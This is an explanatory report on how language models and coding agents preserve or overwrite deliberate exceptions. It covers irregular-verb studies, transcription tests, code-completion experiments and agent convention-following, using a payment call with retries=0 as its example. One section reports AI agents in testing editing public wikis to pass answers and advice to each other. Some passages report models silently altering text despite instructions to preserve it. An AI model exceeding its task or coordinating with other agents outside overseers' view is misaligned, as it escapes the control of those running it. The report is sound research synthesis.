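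Frequency affects what a model retains from training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two language models from 2023 on model-written text for ten generations. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, much as they do in chains of human learners. But an agent's model isn't normally retrained between sessions, and a rule specific to one company's code was probably never in its training data.

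The two accounts of "goed" suggest different outcomes for an agent that has read the payment line. If blocking applies to agents, having the exception in the prompt should be enough, whether the program contains 11 ordinary calls or 119. If the connectionist account applies, the ordinary calls compete with the exception even when both are in the prompt, so 119 should do more harm than 11. You could test this by varying the number of ordinary calls the agent reads. I don't think the fact that language models are neural networks settles the question, because Rumelhart and McClelland's network had to learn its exceptions through training and couldn't look anything up.

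A verb's irregularity also rarely serves a purpose, and nobody lost anything when "help" became regular. When Abe told his father "I writed on it", his father understood and carried on talking. A wrongly added retry can go unnoticed too, until a reply gets lost and the retry charges a customer twice.

Some irregular forms are easier to pronounce than their regular alternatives. "Bled" and "bet", for example, avoid the repeated sound in "bleeded" and "betted". Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared 19 verbs of this kind with 34 others and found that ease of pronunciation tended to outweigh the preference for the regular ending. But speakers get that benefit every time they say the word, while an agent can't tell from the payment line what the exception is for.

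Frequent use helps an irregular verb survive by strengthening speakers' memory of it, but frequent edits may make an exception in code less likely to survive, because each edit is another chance to overwrite it. If each edit to the payment file carries a 1% risk of adding the retries, the exception has about an even chance of surviving 69 edits. That many edits would take nearly six years at one a month and about seven months at ten a month.

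## Language models tested on irregular words and nonstandard spelling

English speakers tend to regularize irregular verbs when they forget the irregular form. A language model might not make the same mistakes, because it can have every example still in its prompt when it answers. Researchers have checked this with tests that linguists normally give to people. They have also asked models to copy text that looks wrong, which is closer to what an agent does when it edits the code around an exception.

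### The nine nouns, given to two models

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) tested two OpenAI models on both versions of the nine-noun language that Schuler and colleagues had taught to children. The models read 13 short paragraphs, such as one in which Joy's sister gives her four "dayginpo", and then filled in the plurals of six new nouns. Each model went through each version 15 times, with the paragraphs in three orders. The table compares how often models and people used "ka", the regular plural ending, for the new nouns.

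| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of plurals with "ka" in the lessons | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |

o3-mini seemed to match probabilities, as adults tend to, but gpt-4o used the most common marker much less than the lessons did. Its use of that marker fell sharply when most nouns were exceptions, as the children's did. When most nouns were regular, the children nearly always used "ka", but no gpt-4o run used it every time. Ma and Xu conclude that gpt-4o was responding to how many nouns took "ka" and o3-mini to how often "ka" appeared. The percentages don't show what gpt-4o wrote instead, so it is unclear whether the model reduced the variation or spread its choices across several markers.

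The o3-mini average also combines very different runs, since some used "ka" every time and others rarely or never did, much like the individual adults. Ma and Xu call this probability matching, but a run that always writes "ka" has regularized completely, whatever the average over 15 runs. Individual runs matter for coding agents because a developer who asks for one function gets the output of a single run.

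In another of their experiments, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence in an invented grammar, including the correct ones. In many runs, its stated reason was that the sentences didn't exactly match the examples. The model seemed to follow frequencies in one task but went by exact matches in this one, so I wouldn't treat either result as a general tendency.

OpenAI has since superseded both models, and nobody appears to have published the same test on later ones. The test also can't show whether models preserve exceptions, because they only had to inflect new nouns, and nothing about those nouns made "ka" right or wrong.

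### Rules that should extend to new words

Linguists call this kind of exercise a wug test, after an invented noun. Sometimes an irregular answer is also acceptable. For *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), researchers invented verbs by changing a letter or two in real irregular ones, then asked 28 volunteers for the past tenses. The answers for "veed" included "veeded", "ved" and "vode".

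The payment rule differs because it has a definite answer for new cases. English has a similar restriction on adjectives such as "asleep", so people say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models follow this restriction and extend it to invented adjectives of the same type. With familiar adjectives, the models followed it as people do. People also extended it to the invented adjectives, but GPT-5.4 preferred to put those before the noun 75% of the time, compared with 65% for invented adjectives that the restriction doesn't cover.

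This failure resembles a missed exception in code. The researchers note that the models may not have recognized the invented words as members of the restricted group. A function call that charges a card is probably easier to recognize than an adjective from that group, so coding agents may not fail in the same way.

Other work also finds a gap between learning an exception and extending it. In Spanish, "pongo" and "ponga" have a "g" that many other forms of the verb lack. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained models on this pattern and compared their treatment of invented verbs with that of 107 Spanish speakers. The models learned the pattern but didn't extend it as people do.

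Language models may extend patterns by resemblance more than by rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether GPT-J, an early open model, was more likely to turn 200 invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". The paper argues that GPT-J worked by analogy with similar words. If coding agents work this way, a renewal function that charges a card would be safer if it looked like the payment code than if it looked like the tax lookup.

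### Feeding model output back in

*The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) reports a sharper loss of rare forms than Guo and colleagues found when they retrained models on model-written text. In its simulation, sentences with the verb before the subject started at 8%, fell below 1% by the fifth generation and reached 0.2% by the tenth. But the language model only supplied the starting probabilities, and the simulation's allocation step then amplified the more common order in every generation. If each generation had copied the proportions it received, the rarer order would have stayed at about 8% on average, so the result is weak evidence of how models treat their own output.

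*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) had models communicate with each other in an artificial language. On a scale where 1 means every label is distinct, pairs of models scored 0.62 on average and pairs of people 0.84. The models therefore reused labels more, though not in every pair, and reusing a label can erase a distinction that somebody needs.

### Agents copying each other on a wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and used them to pass answers and advice to one another. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analyzed 5,929 of the edits, made under 1,201 usernames, in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. The record is unusually useful because it preserves the page as it stood before each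 edit.

De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 conventions for which agents used two competing forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test, and "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed". For each username's first use of a convention, they compared the form used with the share of that form already on the page. A slope of 1 would mean that agents copied each form in exact proportion to its share. The slopes were 0.94 for names that agents had coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms such as "relay" and "bridge".

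Their model gives the probability that an agent writes form A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A on the page, μ_A is how often an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. Both μ terms act like the default choice in code. Agents that saw only "confirmed" on the page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, and those that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time.

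To test the model, De Marzo and colleagues simulated the wiki and measured how often two uses of a convention agreed. Across the 17 conventions, the simulated and real figures correlated at 0.81. The simulation's average error was 0.069 for two uses on the same page and 0.057 for uses on different pages. Uses on the same page agreed more often than uses on different pages, by 0.19 in the real data and 0.15 in the simulation.

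This kind of copying doesn't drive out the rarer form. Suppose μ_A is 0.05 and μ_B is 0.04, which add up to the average for the coined names, and that 11 of the 12 uses on a page are form A. The next agent writes A with probability

0.05 + 0.91 × 11/12 ≈ 0.88

which is slightly lower than the 0.92 already on the page. Over time, the share drifts toward μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), or about 56%, rather than toward 100%. The agents were therefore closer to probability matching than to regularization.

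Matching would still add retries to most of the shop's new card charges. But neither "R4" nor "#4" was ever wrong, so the wiki can't show whether agents would copy as readily when a setting has consequences.

The page influenced agents more than what other agents had recently written elsewhere. In the 348 first uses where the majority on the page differed from the majority among the last 30 uses across the wiki, agents followed the page 72% of the time. If this carries over to code, the file an agent is editing should influence it more than the rest of the repository, so agents would be more likely to preserve an exception that has others like it nearby.

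This evidence is observational, and the record doesn't include what each agent read. Agents on the same page were often working on the same task, so some may have chosen the same word without copying it. De Marzo and colleagues also counted only the text that agents added, so their results don't show whether agents changed forms that others had written.

### Copying text that looks wrong

An agent that changes `retries=0` to `retries=3` replaces an unusual value in the code with a likely one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would make this kind of error because they are trained to predict likely text. One test used a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so every message has one correct decoding. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13%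 when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models make related errors when they transcribe documents.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 175 page images from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They instructed the models to preserve the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 still corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left "permamentes" unchanged. DocTR, a conventional text-recognition program, didn't seem to correct spelling, but it misread some words. The paper gives four examples of misspellings and doesn't measure how often models corrected them, so it shows only that models can silently correct spelling despite being instructed to preserve it.

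Whether a correction counts as an error depends on what the reader wants. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) notes that historians often modernize spelling on purpose. It reports that models were 84% to 93% accurate on handwritten documents, depending on how capitalization, punctuation and historical spelling were scored.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested models on modernizing the spelling of 7,489 words and punctuation marks from English texts of 1500–1650 while leaving proper names unchanged. The best run, by glm-5.2, matched the human answers 97.98% of the time, but it still changed the name "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter". This task is closer than plain transcription to editing a codebase with deliberate exceptions, because it combines a general instruction to standardize with a specific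 instruction to preserve exceptions.

Tichý and colleagues describe the problem with names as recurring but give no count. An accuracy of 97.98% leaves about 151 mismatches, and wrongly changed names are only some of them. The rest include trouble with Latin, apostrophes and corrupted characters, and a few cases where the model's answer was arguably acceptable. We can't work out how often the model broke the rule without knowing how many names the texts contained.

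### How often models correct what they copy

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words in 1,455 documents and asked 15 systems to transcribe them, measuring how often the systems restored the original words. For example, a model might read "prbolem" and write "problem". The reported share of scrambled English words restored ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash and two conventional programs to 58.6% for olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents.

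Those percentages are shares of the errors on altered words, and the systems copied most altered words correctly. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored roughly 2.8% of them. The same calculation gives about 0.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and 4.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. The prompt contained only a request for the text, with no instruction to keep misspellings.

Lee and colleagues also had one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, read single highlighted words. It restored 4.9% of the scrambled words to their normal spelling, but none of those whose letters had been replaced at random. It restored up to 10% of the words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. An odd form seems most likely to be misread as a familiar one when the two are very similar. The payment line's setting differs from its neighbors' by a single character, though that may not matter in typed code.

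The most careful measurements come from arithmetic. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) composed false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from real handwriting and asked models to transcribe them. A model that writes 333 has repaired the equation. A model can also produce the arithmetically correct answer by misreading a digit, so the researchers estimated how many repairs ordinary misreadings would produce and compared that with the actual number.

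On clean images, ten open models repaired between 1.0% and 10.4% of false equations. In a second test with new equations, GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs (3.4% of readings), compared with 4.0 expected from misreading alone. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 (1.2%), compared with 1.6 expected. GPT-6.1 Sol's 10 repairs, compared with 2.9 expected, were too few to rule out misreading.

The models could often read the digit they changed. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked for one digit and then for the whole equation in the same reply, and some replies gave the digit correctly but wrote a different one in the equation. This happened in up to 13.7% of a model's replies when the arithmetic favored the other digit. So asking an agent whether it has noticed an exception may not ensure that the agent preserves it.

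Instructing the ten open models to copy the equation exactly, even if it was wrong, lowered every model's repair rate, with the range falling from 0.9–8.0% to 0.0–6.2%. Six models still made clearly more repairs than misreading could explain.

Typing the equations made a bigger difference. When the same models received them as text with an instruction to copy them exactly, none repaired more than 0.7%, and five repaired none. Code also reaches an agent as text, so the higher rates for handwriting probably overstate the risk that an agent will change `retries=0`.

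The typed test was easier than an edit in one way, because the model only had to copy text. When a developer asks for better logging, the agent has to change the file and work out which parts to leave alone. An agent that can copy `retries=0` perfectly may still change the line because it looks like a bug.

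## Code completion tests in which the usual continuation is wrong

A model that copies an existing `retries=0` has the right answer in its prompt, but if it has to write the renewal call from scratch, both its training and the surrounding file may lead it to use `retries=3`. Since 2021, researchers have tested similar situations by building programs in which the usual next line is wrong. In most of these tests, the model answers in a single response and can't run its code.

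### What a model draws on to continue a program

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on patterns the model learned in training and on the text in the prompt.

Hindle and colleagues found in 2012 that even simple statistical models predict code better than they predict English. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the gap for Java at 3 to 4 bits of entropy. Each bit halves the number of equally likely options, so Java is 8 to 16 times as predictable as English. According to *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), Java is more repetitive than English even after accounting for grammar, so part of the repetition comes from programmers' choices.

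This makes unusual code look suspicious. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that, in ten Java projects, a statistical model tended to assign lower probability to lines with bugs than to other lines. Deliberate exceptions are also improbable, so what a model has learned about ordinary code counts against the payment line.

Models also copy from the prompt, and researchers partly understand how. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes one type, the induction head. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. In the shop's code, `retries=` has usually come before `3`, so an induction head would favor `3`.

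An induction head relies on heads in earlier layers to find where to copy from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, which retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences. If an agent is rewriting `payments.charge(order, retries=`, the longest match in its prompt is the old payment line, so copying favors `0`. A call to `payments.renew` has no such match. This mechanism could therefore help an agent preserve an existing exception but make it less likely to extend the exception to new code.

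In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words by meaning. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Paraphrasing is often harmless in prose, but it could drop the zero from the payment line.

### Swapping `len` and `print`

In Python, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays the object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so `print(x)` returns the length of `x`. The line is valid and unambiguous, but programmers rarely write anything like it.

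Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used such lines to test whether models follow a program's own definitions or the usual patterns in code. They took 1,000 functions from GitHub, each with a written description and at least two of Python's built-in functions, and above each function they added a line that swapped two of those built-ins. The swap made the original function body wrong, and the correct body was the same code with the two names exchanged. They then calculated how likely each model was to produce each body after reading the swap, the function's first line and its description.

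Every model scored this way ranked the wrong body above the correct one every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models did so by a wider margin. Size made little difference among the CodeGen models, which were trained on code.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models didn't report the necessary probabilities, so the researchers showed them both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Guessing would have been right half the time. Two Claude models were right 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Scores that far below chance mean that the models consistently chose the program that looked normal, which confusion alone wouldn't explain. Hints didn't help in a few longer conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

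The test checks whether one unusual line can override about the strongest pattern a model can learn from Python code, since `len` means the same thing in almost every program. With functions from the projects themselves or from outside libraries, the original GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body, but less strongly. `payments.charge` is that kind of function, so the main result probably overstates the risk to the shop, even for models of that period, which are now long out of date.

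### Prompts that already contain a bug

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early code model called Codex, which is distinct from Codex CLI. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many, than when it contained good examples. This gap was wider for larger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

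Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found errors from both sources in the same model. To test the effect of context, they placed an irrelevant function before each of 164 programming problems. The function ended with a line such as `pass`, which does nothing, or `return False`. Codex repeated that line in 81% of its answers on average, compared with 4.5% without the irrelevant function.

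To test the effect of training, the researchers asked Codex for functions such as one that squares the sum of its inputs. They suspected that programmers more often square the inputs before adding them. Codex got 50% of functions right when the request used the usual order and 17% when it used the reverse. In 75% of the cases where reversing the order caused an error, Codex had written the usual version. The experiment covered only 12 combinations of operations, and the researchers assumed which order was more common without counting.

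Misleading names can also cause errors. Codex solved a set of simple arithmetic requests perfectly, but its accuracy fell below 5% when the requests also specified a contradictory function name, such as `product_plus_2` for a function that adds. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

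*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a deliberate exception. Models completed unfinished functions in which a single operator had been reversed, such as `+=` changed to `-=`. The best model's success rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1%, below the 9.3% it scored with no partial code.

A program with a reversed operator can still work if the remaining code suits it, and the models occasionally wrote such code. This required adapting to an unusual line, as an agent must with the payment rule. When the researchers examined the best model's failures, they found that in 90% of them its common completions were the same as with the usual operator. In other failures, its completions did respond to the change, but the program still didn't work.

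Dinh and colleagues also tried an automatic repair. A program looked for the token whose probability fell furthest below that of the model's first choice, and another model rewrote the line containing it before completion began. This raised the success rate on altered code from 3.1% to 24.9% but lowered it on correct code from 54.9% to 49.6%. Such a tool would probably flag `retries=0` too.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code at places where developers had once made mistakes. On average, the models produced about as many buggy completions as correct ones, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. The models may have been reproducing old code from their training data, or anyone completing the code there may be prone to the same mistake.

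In these tests, models tended to write whatever would normally follow text of that kind. They copied irrelevant lines from the prompt and ignored relevant ones, so the results don't show that they generally rely too much or too little on context.

### Redefined operators and changed libraries

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the complete written rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction. In another, characters from an ancient script from the Caucasus replaced the operators and keywords. In this second version, a model has to learn what the unfamiliar characters mean but has few existing associations to override.

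The table gives the percentage of programs each model got right. Where there is a range, it covers two ways of writing the rules.

| Model | Programs | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | Short | 65–78 | 2–3 | 27–38 |
| QwQ 32B | Short | 98 | 7–71 | 82–86 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 99–100 | 79 | 94–99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short | 99–100 | 97–98 | 94–100 |
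| GPT-5-mini | Long | 51–55 | 14–17 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 69 | 26–39 | 47–49 |

On short programs, typically about 19 lines, the weaker models did much better with new symbols than with swapped ones, so their main problem was the symbols' old meanings rather than the unfamiliar rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with either on short programs, but on computer-generated programs of about 800 lines it lost 20 to 22 points with new symbols and 30 to 43 with swapped ones. The difference between those losses is a rough estimate of how much the old meanings lowered its score. This may be an underestimate, because the new symbols also roughly doubled the number of tokens in the long programs.

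An easier test doesn't contradict the earlier finding, though its results seem to point the other way. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models only whether a program broke one of the language's rules and, if so, which one. On short programs, median accuracy fell by 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones. But the test used five kinds of error, and the swap changed the relevant symbol for only one of them, division by zero. For the other four, a model could assume the symbols had their usual meanings and still be right.

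Updates to real software libraries also change the meaning of familiar code. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested models on 270 changes to Python libraries that came after the models' training. The models at least partly adopted the change 74.64% of the time when the prompt included a short description of it, and 92.87% of the time when the prompt included full documentation. They did worst on changes to existing functions, such as a revised parameter, which they at least partly adopted 87.14% of the time even with full documentation. The payment call is similarly difficult because only one of its settings is unfamiliar.

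Only some of the failures are clearly due to old habits. The researchers examined 195 cases in which a model still hadn't adopted the change after reading the documentation and checking its own work. In 16.4% of them the model used only the old function, and in 42.1% it left out something the change required. Some of those omissions may also come from habit, because leaving out a new parameter can produce exactly the old code. The strongest of the 11 models was GPT-4o mini, so the failure rates are out of date.

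*ALIAS* (2026), a more recent paper, shows how easily a test like this can mislead. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. Replacing the original names with random ones lowered the model's correctness by about a third, but most of the loss came from 78 tasks that required a name the prompt never gave. A model could sometimes guess an original name but not a random one, so the overall loss doesn't reliably measure reliance on remembered code. In the 33 tasks that supplied every name, the loss was 7.3 points and could have been due to chance. Likewise, an agent hasn't disregarded the exception if it never opened the payment file.

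Tools can make a large difference to how well models program in unfamiliar languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models on programming problems in obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only a handful of symbols. The models solved 0–11%, although the top models solved all the same problems in Python or JavaScript. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let agents edit files and run their code. Across four of those languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%.

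The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the obscure languages. When the researchers prohibited this in Brainfuck, Opus went from solving 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents had therefore succeeded partly by avoiding the unfamiliar language. These languages were also strange without contradicting a specific habit. Running the code helps only if it reveals mistakes, and the agent would need a test that simulates a lost reply to catch a wrongly added retry.

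By 2025, the best model tested could follow swapped meanings in short programs but not reliably in long ones. The redefinition tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the current failure rate is unknown, and the 2023 results shouldn't be used to estimate it.

### Misunderstanding an exception or overriding it

An agent that gives the renewal call three retries may not have recognized that the payment rule applies, or it may have recognized this and written the usual setting anyway. The finished code looks the same in both cases.

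To try to rule out the first explanation, Thimmaiah and colleagues had the models match formal rules to plain English descriptions before the main test, including the rules with swapped meanings. Most models scored nearly perfectly, so they could read the rules they later failed to apply. But matching one rule to its description is much easier than applying dozens in sequence, and a model could understand each rule and still lose track. On long programs, the models made many errors even when the rules had their usual meanings.

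Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a model is misaligned if it gives an answer the user doesn't want even though it can give the right one and can tell which one the user wants. Codex could write better code, since it did so after good examples. The researchers assumed that it could also easily learn to recognize an instruction to write correct code. They considered whether Codex did worse after buggy examples because the bugs were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much because such bugs are common in the code it learned from.

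An experimenter could ask an agent how many retries the shop's renewal call should have and why, then ask for the code in a fresh session, since answering the question could remind the agent of the rule. If the agent explains that a retry could bill the customer twice but then writes `retries=3`, it understood the rule but didn't follow it. If it recommends three retries, it didn't understand the exception. A clearer comment might help an agent that misunderstood the exception, but one that already understands it may need a different remedy.

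### A simple sum of the influences

Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between those tokens, so raising one score by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes induction heads as raising the score of the token they copy.

This suggests a simple model of the renewal call. Let L be the log-odds of `retries=3` over `retries=0`:

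L = 0.5 + 0.2n − 1.5m − r

The 0.5 is the preference from training, n is the number of ordinary calls in the prompt, and m is the number of payment calls without retries. A payment call has more weight because it resembles the new call more closely. The last term, r, is 4 if the prompt contains a priority rule against retrying payments and 0 if it doesn't. All these weights are invented, and nobody has measured them for a coding agent.

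The probability of `retries=3` is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which gives the following results:

| What the prompt contains | L | Chance of `retries=3` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No calls and no rule | 0.5 | 62% |
| 11 ordinary calls | 2.7 | 94% |
| 11 ordinary calls and the payment call | 1.2 | 77% |
| 11 ordinary calls, the payment call and the rule | −2.8 | 6% |
| 30 ordinary calls, the payment call and the rule | 1.0 | 73% |

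The exception is less likely than the usual continuation whenever L is above zero. With the payment call in the prompt but no rule, this happens once there are more than five ordinary calls, and adding the rule raises that threshold to 25. The same instruction could therefore work in a small program and fail in a larger one.

The sum also suggests that agents should miss exceptions more often than they overwrite them. When an agent rewrites the existing payment line, the old text matches almost exactly. If that match has a weight of 6 instead of 1.5, L falls to −3.3 even without a rule, which gives a 4% chance of adding retries. A request to make all the calls consistent would raise L again.

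The model gives every ordinary call the same weight, though the hundredth probably adds less than the second. It also leaves out placement, which can matter in ways that a count of examples cannot explain. Finally, it treats an instruction as one more factor to weigh against the ordinary calls. But if the blocking account of "goed" also holds for agents, an agent that has understood the payment rule would disregard those calls, however many there were.

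The sum also doesn't account for reasoning before the answer. A model that first writes "this charges a card, so it must not retry" has added a strong new influence to its own prompt, but that may not be enough. When Thimmaiah and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, its score on short programs rose from 24–26% to 65–78% with the usual meanings but fell from 6% to 2–3% with swapped meanings.

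## Experiments that set existing code against a new instruction

A coding agent, unlike the models in most of the completion tests, may find precedents that disagree with each other and an instruction that contradicts all of them. Zhu and colleagues varied these influences one at a time in 5,625 agent sessions.

Most of the sessions used a task manager written in Python with Flask, a web framework. It had six endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request), each in its own file. Three created, updated and listed tasks, and three did the same for projects. The agent had to add a seventh endpoint that retrieves a single task. The three task files are the local precedent for it, and the project files show how the program handles a similar but separate type of data.

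The researchers picked six details that a programmer could reasonably write in either of two ways. For example, the new endpoint could return a task's ID as a number (`"id": 1`) or as text (`"id": "1"`). For each detail, they called one version the baseline and the other the alternative. Hidden tests accepted both, so an agent couldn't fail because of which version it chose. A separate program recorded the choice.

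The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol running in Codex CLI. All four models have newer successors. Every combination of agent, detail and condition got 15 runs, each on a fresh copy of the program.

### Defaults, and how precedent reversed them

After Zhu and colleagues deleted all six endpoints, the agents wrote the same version of each detail in 359 of 360 runs, even though the models came from two companies and ran in two harnesses. Zhu and colleagues point out that each of these defaults was the most direct way to write the code. Returning an ID as text, for example, takes a conversion that the task doesn't require.

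They then restored the six endpoints and made all of them use the version the agents hadn't chosen. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. Without examples, the agents had used a lookup table to find priority labels in 59 of 60 runs, but they never used one when the six endpoints had a chain of `if` statements.

A nearly universal default can therefore still be completely overridden by existing code. These defaults were matters of taste, though. A model that leaves retries out of payment code because it has learned they can cause double charges may stick to that more firmly than to a naming style, but this experiment did not test that.

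### When the existing files disagree

The shop's program doesn't follow one pattern throughout, so the middle conditions of the experiment resemble it more closely. Zhu and colleagues put the alternative in one, two or three of the task files and left the project files at the baseline. Across all six details, agents wrote the alternative in 21% of runs with one such file, 49% with two and 96% with three. They also tested the reverse, with the alternative only in project files. The table gives the share of runs that used the alternative, with the four agents combined.

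| Alternative version | No endpoints | 1 task file | 2 task files | 3 task files | 3 project files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDs as text, not numbers | 0% | 22% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| `projectId`, not `project_id` | 0% | 12% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply wrapped in an outer `data` field | 0% | 0% | 7% | 78% | 0% |
| `is_completed`, not `completed` | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Errors passed to a central handler | 0% | 45% | 70% | 100% | 10% |
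| Lookup table, not an `if` chain | 98% | 45% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The project files had little effect on which pattern the agents chose. When one, two or three of these files used the alternative, agents adopted it in 13 of 1,079 runs, and in all 13 runs all three files used it. The agents hadn't overlooked these files. In 45 Sonnet runs on the ID question, the project files were always in the agent's context, and in 22 of those runs Sonnet explicitly discussed the conflicting formats before following the task files.

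This suggests that in the shop, a lot depends on where the developer wants the renewal code. The nearest precedent is `retries=0` in the payment file but `retries=3` in a subscriptions file full of ordinary calls, where the payment rule would be another file's convention. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether location or subject matter was responsible for their result, because the task files were both nearer and more closely related to the new endpoint. In the shop, the renewal code could be far from the payment code and still closely related to it, since a renewal charges a card wherever its code is.

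Distant code may have more influence when there's no closer code to contradict it. In one part of *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents built a new web application from scratch next to finished ones that they didn't need for the task. The share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 7.8 percentage points higher on average when the neighboring applications were secure than when they were insecure. Neighboring applications whose security flaws couldn't occur in the new one had little consistent effect, so the insecure code wasn't just making the agents less careful in general.

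### Which file holds the odd example

Raising the number of files that contain the alternative from one to two also changes which files contain it. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the number fixed and varied which files contained the alternative, in four combinations of agent and detail.

Agents wrote the alternative more often when a single example was in the file that lists tasks (21 of 60 runs) than when it was in the file that creates tasks or the one that updates them (4 of 120). On field names, Sonnet adopted the alternative in 11 of 15 runs with one example in the listing file, but in none with an example in each of the other two files. GPT-6 Sol never adopted text IDs from a single example, whichever file it was in. With two examples, it adopted them in anywhere from 0 to 15 of 15 runs, depending on which two files contained them. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus.

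Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the listing file matters. The agents may have treated it as the closest match, since listing tasks and retrieving one task both read data, while the other two endpoints write it. This is a guess, but it would fit the way induction heads copy from the best-matching text.

The 21% figure also depends on placement. The main experiment always put its single example in the listing file, which was the most influential position wherever position made a difference. In the four combinations tested with every position, the average across the three positions was 25 of 180, or 14%. Results from 15 runs are also noisy. With the example in the same file both times, Sonnet adopted the alternative field names 7 times in the main experiment and 11 times in the follow-up.

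### Whether the agents regularized

Zhu and colleagues' published counts allow a rough test for regularization, though the study wasn't designed to test for it. In the condition with one odd task file, that file is one of three local task files (33%) and one of six endpoints in the program (17%). The agents used its version in 21% of runs, which is less than its share of the task files and slightly more than its share of the whole program.

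Entropy, the measure of variation from the laboratory studies, also gives a result that depends on which files are counted. The task files contain 0.92 bits of variation, all six endpoints in the program contain 0.65, and the agents' combined output contains 0.73. The agents therefore removed variation compared with the task files but added some compared with the whole program. With two odd files, the input has 0.92 bits on either count, and the output rises to 1.00, the maximum for two versions.

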